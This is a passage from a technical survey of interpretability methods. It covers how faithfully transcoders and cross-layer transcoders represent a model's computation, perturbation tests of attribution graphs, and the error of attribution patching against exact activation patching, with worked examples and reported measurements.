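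This should work for a single ReLU layer because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over its active neurons, each contributing the product of its output and input weights. The Jacobian therefore reflects the weights and which neurons are active together, but reordering the neurons doesn't change it, nor does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. The argument doesn't extend to the overall Jacobian of several layers, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, including the pair that violated implementation invariance.

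With Jacobian matching, a transcoder could also get the right derivatives without the right mechanism by using barely active features. If such a feature has large weights and a very negative constant, it can add almost nothing to the output or to some sparsity penalties while still adding a lot to the Jacobian. Olah found that a penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduced this problem.

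A perfect match may not be desirable if the original model uses superposition. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones for the other things. The weak components are side effects of sharing neurons, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be harder to understand without being more correct. Olah describes all these results as very preliminary.

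This makes measurements on real models hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and of the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely resemble a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Part of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable, because a few active features can't reproduce a Jacobian that thousands of neurons contribute to. But in late layers, an equal number of the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher, so the transcoder also missed structure that it could have captured.

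Larger dictionaries may not improve the match between Jacobians. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the match seemed to get worse as they scaled up transcoders for the 18-layer model. Their alternative, which learns small linear maps that are each active on few inputs, matched the Jacobian substantially better.

### Two steps described as one

Olah points out that a transcoder can't differ very much from the original, because it has to produce the right result after every layer. If two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its first-layer features can also supply the output of the second layer, so a single nonlinear step can replace two.

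Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model in which this happens. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

for four inputs that are each +1 (true) or −1 (false). They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
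$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the comparison.

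A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features produced these outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding values.

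An ordinary per-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features, like the original neuron, took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and were active only when the expression was true.

The cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model computes its answer. It has paths from the inputs to the intermediate values and separate paths from the inputs to the answer, but none from the intermediate values to the answer. In the original model, the answer depends entirely on the intermediate values. When the researchers cut the connection between the model's two layers, it could no longer compute the expression.

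Ameisen and colleagues warned that a cross-layer transcoder could reach zero error on its training data and still learn a fundamentally different function. They hoped to limit this risk by training on varied data and by requiring the transcoder to match every layer's output, not just the final one. The Boolean example meets both conditions as fully as it can, since its training data contains every valid input and the transcoder matches both layers.

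### Why the penalty favors shortcuts

The training penalty depends on how many features are active at once, so it doesn't necessarily discourage shortcuts that approximate a deep computation in one step. These shortcuts usually take many more features, but a large lookup table can have very few active entries. On the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the original neurons $e$, $g$ and $i$ are active. One lookup feature for this combination can replace all three, just as the datapoint feature replaced three features in Olah's model.

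With cross-layer transcoders, training favors the shortcut even more. Some training methods fix the number of active features, and a feature counts only once however many later layers it writes to. The method of Ameisen and colleagues also penalizes the size of what a feature writes, but it measures this size as the length of a single vector that joins the feature's vectors for all layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas separate features for each layer would have a total length of $N$. For four layers, the penalized length is 2 for one feature and 4 for four features.

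This discount is useful when several layers add to the same feature without using each other's results, because one cross-layer feature then describes their work well. Merging the layers also leaves fewer places where a missing feature could break a path. But training rewards merging equally whether the layers repeat each other's work or build on it. Lange and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by cutting the connection between the layers in the original model. The behavior should survive the cut if the layers only repeat each other.

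They also suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove the discount, or letting features write only to the next few layers. Neither has been tested systematically. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, adding up the lengths separately hardly changed the distribution of active features across layers.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

A shortcut relies more on early features, and there is some evidence of this in real models. Lange and colleagues trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which they also trained jointly on all layers, the number of active features was similar across layers.

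Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a less extreme pattern in Qwen3-8B. They let a cross-layer transcoder distribute 360 active features per token over 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. The third layer got 13.8, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct, while the last layer got only 0.9. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, got the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. Active features therefore shift towards earlier layers but don't concentrate in the first one. The counts don't show whether this shift is a harmful shortcut or a sensible merger.

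Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B differ more sharply between the two kinds of transcoder. Lange and colleagues compared how much each layer's features contributed to the model's top answer on several dozen prompts. The contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Different research groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so cross-layer writing may not explain all of the difference.

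One prompt shows how much the choice of dictionary can matter to a reader. The MIT License, a standard software license, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two graphs explain this differently:

- In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "selling" and "sold". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The model seems to use general grammar, with a small amount of memorized text on top.
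- In the cross-layer graph, a feature for "sell" connects mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. The model seems to have simply memorized the license. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features.

The researchers then tested the present-tense features in the original model. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license text they had made up.

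This is good evidence that the original model responds to the present-tense direction, and that the cross-layer graph left out something relevant. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the per-layer account, because changing a direction can affect the output even if the model doesn't normally reach its answer through the chain of features in the graph. One critic of the study also thought that this transcoder might merely have failed to learn one feature, and a single prompt can't show whether cross-layer transcoders in general have the same problem.

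In two open-source cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

Researchers can also test circuit tracing on a real model whose mechanism they already partly understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire found cross-layer features that broadly did the same, but some looked more like entries in a table, such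 as one that contributed to the answer only when the starting year was 11. Some of the most influential features hardly depended on the starting year. Goodfire had selected the features using a single prompt, which may have favored narrow ones.

Lindsey and colleagues have a similar worry about the lookup-table features for addition, such as "\_6 + \_9". They consider the description accurate in some sense, but other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. A list of digit combinations would miss this structure even if every entry were right.

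### How far the Boolean example generalizes

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their model is extremely small. A lookup table for 16 inputs needs only a few features, but one for everything a language model can read would be impossibly large. A transcoder for a real model may therefore have to keep many of the intermediate steps. The researchers also accept that Gemma may have memorized the license text, in which case the cross-layer graph is faithful and the per-layer transcoders introduced steps that don't exist.

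Some critics question whether the wrong steps matter if the predictions are right. They consider an unfaithful graph a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and they wanted to see the Boolean transcoder fail on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues reply that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication.

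The Boolean model can make this dispute concrete. Consider a hand-built lookup table with four features, one for each combination that makes the expression true. The feature for $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

and the other three differ only in their signs. The sum of the four features equals $i$ for all 16 valid inputs, and in fact for every input whose values lie between −1 and 1. The table below compares it with the original model in three situations.

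| Situation | Answer of the original model | Answer of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1, b = -1, c = 1, d = -1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a = 1, b = -2, c = 0, d = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| First input again, with $e$ set to 0 before the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The critics' test would show that the lookup table is the wrong description, but only on inputs well outside the normal range. Intervening on $e$ shows this on an ordinary input, because the lookup table doesn't use $e$ to compute the answer. Either description is safe for predicting outputs within the normal range. But people read attribution graphs to learn about the intermediate steps, often so that they can change them, and the lookup table gets those steps wrong. An exact decomposition can describe steps that the model doesn't take, and here comparing outputs on ordinary inputs without intervening would not have revealed the error.

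## Perturbation experiments on features in the graph

Lange and colleagues could show that a graph was wrong because they had built the model themselves. With a trained language model, researchers can instead use the graph to predict the effect of changing a feature, make that change in the original model, and compare the result with the prediction. Graphs are moderately good at ranking changes by how much they matter. They are much worse at predicting the size of an effect, and their accuracy falls with each layer between the change and the measurement.

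### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to several layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output in the original model depends partly on layer 2's output. Subtracting the feature's contribution at both layers during a normal run would lower layer 3's output twice, once directly and once through layer 2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with a method they call constrained patching:

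1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and edit the recorded MLP outputs in that range. To multiply the activation of feature $s$ by $M$, they change the output $y^\ell$ of layer $\ell$ to $y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s d_s^{\ell}$, where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the feature writes to that layer.
3. They run the rest of the model with the edited outputs in place. MLPs after the range respond to the change, but attention patterns stay as recorded.

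The number $M$ is the steering factor. A factor of 0 ablates the feature, and a factor of −1 flips its sign, which is twice as large a change.

Within the range, the fixed MLP outputs leave only the direct path, so the experiment largely repeats the calculation behind the edge. For a target that reads its input there, the graph predicts that the preactivation will change by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

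and only the normalization denominators could make the result differ.

The main test of the graph is whether it correctly predicts effects further along a chain. Suppose feature A in layer 1 excites B in layer 4, which excites C in layer 8. If researchers suppress A in layers 1 to 3, whether C weakens depends on how the original model's later MLPs respond. If they extend the range to layer 7, B still weakens, but the fixed MLP outputs stop that change from affecting anything else, so C changes only through its direct edge from A.

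The range of layers over which a feature is suppressed affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say DA\_". Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended further, because a range that covers these later features also prevents them from responding.

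An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to one another. It captures more of the total effect, but it measures the transcoder's response rather than the underlying model's, and errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention during the experiment hides errors that arise because the graph treats attention as fixed. In the earlier example of a head that copies "Sally", the graph predicts that the feature marking an aunt's name has no effect through that head. An experiment with frozen attention would also measure no effect, even though the feature does have one when the model runs normally. Good agreement under frozen attention therefore supports only the part of the graph that describes what the model computes given its attention patterns.

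### Influence compared with ablation

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a feature's influence on the output predicts the effect of removing that feature. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence, which counts all paths to the output, predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

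The correlation between influence scores and measured effects supports using influence for pruning, since the features that pruning keeps tend to have larger effects. It doesn't test whether the scores match the effects in size. The researchers correlated the logarithms of the two quantities, and that correlation would still be perfect if every measured effect were a hundred times the influence score.

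They then tested influence between features, again on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in its own layer and the next two, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The average Spearman correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

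The figure of 0.72 is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy. Some of the agreement comes almost for free, because targets in the three layers after the source receive only its direct effect. Some of the disagreement doesn't count against the graph either. Influence includes paths through features inside the patched range, which the experiment blocks, and it measures a source's share of the gross input to a target, ignoring signs. Consider two targets, each with a threshold of zero and no constant:

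| | Inputs | Influence of the first input | Drop in activation on removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 and −8 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Target 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 67% |

The effect on target 2 ranks higher by influence, but the effect on target 1 is larger. The edges are exactly right in both cases, and someone using the signed edges and the threshold would have predicted both drops correctly.

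The rank correlation can also be high when the errors are large. If a graph predicts drops of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% in four features, and the measured drops are 1%, 2%, 3% and 90%, the Spearman correlation is 1. The test also uses absolute values, so it can't detect a feature that rises when the graph implies it should fall. Ranking is enough for deciding which features to examine, but predicting whether suppressing a feature will change the model's answer also requires the sign and size of the effect.

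### The replacement model compared with the original

The most demanding test by Ameisen and colleagues compares how the internal states of the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same perturbation, with attention frozen in both. At every later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed state from its perturbed one. They then compared the two resulting vectors, which are the change predicted by the replacement model and the true change in the original.

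The experiments changed one token position at a time by altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, or adding a random direction. The paper treats altering a feature as the most realistic method, because a random direction may fall where the model is relatively inactive, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These numbers are related. If the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one and the cosine similarity is $c$, the squared error divided by the squared length of the true change is

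$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

A prediction of no change has $r = 0$ and an error of 1. With $c = 0.8$, an error of 0.4 means that $r$ is either 1 or 0.6. If these averages describe a typical case, the predicted change one layer later is about the right size or somewhat too small. Part of the agreement may arise because the residual stream carries the original perturbation forward in both models.

The agreement gets worse with every further layer. The direction of the predicted change deteriorates gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on its size as potentially catastrophic. For example, if the cosine similarity fell to 0.5 and the predicted change were three times as long as the actual change, the formula would give an error of 7. The prediction would still point roughly the right way, but its error would be seven times that of predicting no change.

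Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster.

These results seem at odds with the many case studies in which suppressing a feature had the expected effect, but those studies are weaker tests of the graph. The researchers usually change a group of features together, check only whether the effects have the right direction, and report results for the range of layers with the largest effect.

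### Measurements by other researchers

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on image generators, with fewer restrictions on how the model could respond. From each of 86 graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. They removed one feature at a time, at one position, by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output in the original model. They let everything downstream respond, including attention and normalization, and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29 features. They later repeated the test on two other image generators.

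| Model | Location of the target feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | image positions | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | text positions | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | image positions | 80 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | image positions | 80 | 0.58 |

The result for image positions is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported, and it is arguably more impressive because the experiment didn't hold attention or nearby MLPs fixed. But these results are averages, and the correlation for individual FLUX.1 [schnell] graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they are not a random sample, although the researchers didn't select the pairs within each graph by hand.

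The Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves, were higher on average, at 0.77 for image positions and 0.74 for text positions. Pearson correlations give the most weight to a few very large values, and the graphs predicted those well. The predictions were much less precise for pairs with low or middling influence, where two pairs with about the same predicted influence could have measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

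Larger graphs raised the Spearman correlation only slightly. It went from 0.66 to 0.69 on 30 targets when the search could trace back from 1,500 features instead of 500, so omitted features probably explain little of the shortfall.

A stricter test would compare the measured effects with the signed sum over paths, which has the same units, unlike influence.

Mazur and colleagues also checked some predictions against the finished images. In the graph for a feature that detects reflections, one feature in the previous layer contributed far more than any other. Suppressing it removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Equally strong suppression of two features from the same layer, with about 1% of the first feature's direct contribution, changed none of the 85 images. The contributions in the graph therefore correctly indicated which of the three features affected the images.

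In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested individual edges in attribution graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B. Their graphs connect sparse autoencoder features at four layers, and each node covers a whole turn of a conversation. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in a graph, they added a small vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's preactivation. They ran 36,000 of these interventions across three kinds of autoencoder and 300 conversations.

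The sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The correlations between edge weight and effect were substantial but fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues suggest that longer texts accumulate more of the effects that a linear estimate omits.

This is good evidence about the direction of strong edges, but it provides no evidence about weak ones, and adding a small vector is an easier case than removing a feature. The correlations also understate the accuracy of the estimates, because an edge weight includes the source's activation, whereas the added vector had the same length for every feature. Even perfect estimates would not have correlated perfectly with the effects.

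### Why researchers push features below zero

Many experiments set a feature's activation to a negative value, which never occurs in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's output. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often need activations well above its usual range. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the role the graph suggests.

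Perturbing a feature in the graph may have little effect for several reasons. Other features may carry much of the same information, the transcoder's error may contain more of it, and constrained patching covers only some of the layers the feature writes to. In the acronym example, flipping the sign of the "say \_A" group had little effect on the answer. This group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D\_", and acts mostly through "say DA\_". Suppressing it more strongly, with a steering factor of −5, did affect the answer.

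Large factors make it easier to see the direction of an effect but harder to test its size. In the earlier example of a target with an activation of 2.7 and an edge of 3 from source X, the predicted and actual changes are:

| Steering factor for X | Predicted change in preactivation | Actual change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −3 | −2.7 |
| −1 | −6 | −2.7 |
| −5 | −18 | −2.7 |

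Once the target is off, pushing harder can't lower it further. Strong interventions also take the model further from any state it normally reaches.

A researcher who can freely choose how much to strengthen or weaken features has more chances to get the expected result. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes prompts that a model answered wrongly, apparently because copying features outweighed reasoning features. Strengthening the reasoning features and weakening the copying features always produced the right answer, but the researchers had searched factors of 1 to 30 for the reasoning features and −30 to −1 for the copying features to find the best values. The result shows that these feature directions can control the answer, but not that the graph predicted how much control they have at their normal strength.

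*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) attempts to reproduce a result from Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. The original study reports neither steering strengths nor baseline probabilities for this result, which makes a direct comparison impossible. In small open models, the interventions produced a response curve of the same shape. However, none of the probes found features for planned words at the end of the preceding line, where the original study describes them. Models can therefore respond similarly to an intervention even when researchers can't find the same features in them.

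### Where the errors come from

A graph's prediction can fail for several reasons, and the experiments are not all sensitive to the same ones. The original model may also partly compensate for an ablation (self-repair).

| Possible source of error | Influence between features (Ameisen and colleagues) | Replacement model and original (Ameisen and colleagues) | Influence between features (Mazur and colleagues) |
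|---|---|---|---|
| Features cross their thresholds | yes | no | yes |
| Normalization responds | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention responds | no | no | yes |
| The transcoder's error changes | yes | yes | yes |
| The transcoder uses a different mechanism | yes | yes | yes |

A small simulation on a personal blog, *One Nonlinearity Left*, illustrates how much thresholds can matter. It suppressed one feature in layer 1 of a toy network with eight layers of 96 features, then compared the change predicted by the graph's linear weights with the true change. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.997 one layer later, 0.796 after two layers and 0.483 after six. About 20 features per layer crossed their thresholds. Freezing the normalization denominators hardly improved the later predictions, so *One Nonlinearity Left* attributes about 95% of the error to thresholds.

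The author presents this as an explanation for the decay that Ameisen and colleagues found, but it can't be the main one. Their local replacement model recomputes its features after a change, so features can switch on and off, yet its predictions still deteriorated. The toy network also has no attention and no separate original model, so several other sources of decay can't occur in it. It shows that thresholds alone can make a linear prediction inaccurate within a few layers, which is more relevant to influence scores than to the replacement model.

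Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators distort effect sizes. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also raises the denominator, which shrinks all of the next layer's inputs. If a change is as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the denominator rises by 41%, and the change reaches the next layer at only 71% of its size in the frozen model. The mismatch can then grow from layer to layer. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the comparison with unfrozen denominators would test it directly.

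The transcoder's reconstruction error, the part of the MLP output it misses, may carry information that the answer depends on. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for some translation prompts in Gemma 2 2B, ablating essentially all of the most active transcoder features did not change the answer. The paper attributes this at least partly to information in the reconstruction error, though less active features or self-repair could also have preserved the answer.

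Ameisen and colleagues found that with larger dictionaries, predictions of the direction of change got slightly worse, and predictions of its size got worse still. If fixed error terms were the main problem, predictions should have improved, because larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. The result suggests that the transcoder's features use a different mechanism from the MLPs they replace and so respond differently to changes, as in Olah's toy model.

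Shabalin and Piotrowski give further evidence that accurate reconstruction isn't enough. They built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B from only the most active neurons of each MLP, with a trained linear correction to the output. It reconstructed the MLP outputs considerably worse than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Transcoders therefore reconstruct some parts of the MLP output that have little effect on the model's behavior and miss some that have more. The comparison didn't measure responses to perturbation, but they also found that the Jacobians of transcoders match those of MLPs poorly, which also suggests that accurate reconstruction isn't enough.

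## First-order estimates compared with exact patching

Researchers can separate the error of the linear approximation from a graph's other errors by working with the original model, without a transcoder and with nothing frozen. They use a gradient to estimate the effect of a change, then make the change and compare the actual effect with the estimate. The estimates tend to be accurate for small changes to a single component, but much less accurate for some of the components that matter most.

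### Attribution patching and its error

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt and measures the change in an output score, such as the difference between two logits. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B.

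Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M(a)$ is the output score as a function of the component's activation $a$, and the patch changes $a$ by $\delta$, the exact effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

An edge weight is also a derivative multiplied by an activation, but the derivative is the frozen one.

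The estimate goes wrong because the slope changes on the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Let $g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The exact effect is the integral of $g'(t)$, whereas the estimate uses $g'(0)$ all the way. The difference is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, g''(t)\, dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. The quadratic term is what the error would be if the curvature stayed constant, and the remainder $\Phi$ comes from changes in the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the remainder is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ limits how fast $H$ can change along the way. Halving the patch therefore halves the estimate, but divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

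The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a head carries a source with activation $a$ to a logit, where it would add $8a$ at full attention. Suppose also that a stronger source draws less attention, so that the attention weight is $1 - a/2$. The head then contributes

$$M(a) = 8a\left(1 - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)$$

to the logit. This is 3 at $a = 0.5$ and 0 at $a = 2$, so patching $a$ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the logit by 3. The slope at 0.5 is 4, so attribution patching predicts a rise of $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The second derivative is −8 everywhere, which gives a quadratic term of $\tfrac12 \times (-8) \times 1.5^2 = -9$ and accounts for the whole error.

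### Measured errors

In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and the paper takes this to mean that the estimates were about twice too large. But scatter can also produce a slope below 1, and in an ordinary regression with this slope and $R^2$, the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. The paper has better evidence of overestimation for one outlying connection. Moving gradually towards the other prompt traced a concave curve, so the initial slope was too steep and the estimate based on it was too large.

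Zhang and Wang tested five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They either swapped names in the Mary-and-John task or replaced one token of a prompt with a random one. The table gives the median error relative to the exact effect and, where they tested several models, the range across them. The last column shows the error after they added the quadratic term to the estimate.

| Patched component | Attribution patching | With the quadratic term |
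|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Whole MLP outputs (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 46% | 16% |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

Attribution patching's error is small for the typical head but can be large for the heads with the largest effects. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error averaged between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th, so someone looking for the circuit would probably have dropped it.

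Zhang and Wang conclude that the error in first-order estimates comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. As their main evidence, they compare the network's curvature (the second derivative of the output score with respect to a neuron's input $z$) with the local curvature (the second derivative of the neuron's activation function $f$). Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

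This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If $h = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dh}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2 M}{dh^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term on the right is the neuron's own nonlinearity multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the neuron. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with $f''(z)$ alone. Sensitivity differs greatly between neurons, so the correlation could be weak even if the first term made up the whole error. The first term probably does make up most of the error for neurons, because patching a neuron after its activation function removes this term, and doing so in Pythia-410M lowered the median error from 35% to 4%. The conclusion holds for attention heads, because the researchers patched the heads' outputs, which only reach nonlinearities further downstream.

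### Detecting and correcting the error

Researchers can compute the quadratic term without building the matrix $H$, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of the patch. This costs about three times as much as an ordinary backward pass. Zhang and Wang also use the term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top} H \delta\right|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

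A score near 1 means the omitted curvature could cancel or double the estimate. The example above scores $9/6 = 1.5$, and the underestimated GPT-2 head scored 1.32. The score requires no exact patching, but it gives many false alarms. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

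The correction moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th place, with an estimate of 0.404, still only about half of its true effect. It hardly changed the overall rankings of heads, which before correction had between 68% and 86% of pairs in the right order, depending on the model and task. The correction mainly improves the estimates of effect sizes, which improves decisions about whether borderline components belong in a circuit.

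The quadratic term can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a score follows the saturating curve $1 - e^{-a}$ and a patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is 0.95 and the first-order estimate is 3. Adding the quadratic term gives −1.5, which is further off. Similarly, for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, the correction raised the error for the top five components from 22% to 47%. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each one. Five steps give 0.88 in the example and lowered Pythia's error to 18%.

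On factual prompts, however, the error for Pythia-410M was still 64% with five steps, compared with 69% for plain attribution patching. Integrated gradients along the patch also ended at 64%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Since they agree closely with each other but not with the measured effects, something other than curvature probably causes much of the remaining difference.

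### Errors that components share

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching's errors for many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Each component also tends to be off in the same way across prompts for the same task. Averaging over many prompts therefore doesn't remove the error, but a few exact measurements can reveal it.

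On a single prompt, GUIDED-AP exactly patches a small sample of components, chosen to include both large and small estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked, then uses the rest of its budget to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements for the 14,336 neurons of each layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

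The estimates were already good in total before these improvements. After GUIDED-AP, the summed errors on Gemma-2-9B were about 1% of the summed effects.

The method measures some heads exactly on earlier prompts, then corrects each head's estimated average effect by its average past error. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75–79% in two Qwen models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the Mary-and-John task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because the sample was again unrepresentative. The method had measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were large.

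### Earlier corrections

Before this work, researchers dealt with causes of error one at a time. Kramár and colleagues identified two that made important components look unimportant.

One source of error in first-order estimates is saturated attention. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the attention score has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. With two positions, for example, a score advantage of 6 gives the leading position a weight of 0.998. If a patch changes the advantage to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the first-order estimate is −0.02. AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each such patch and uses the gradient only for the steps after them.

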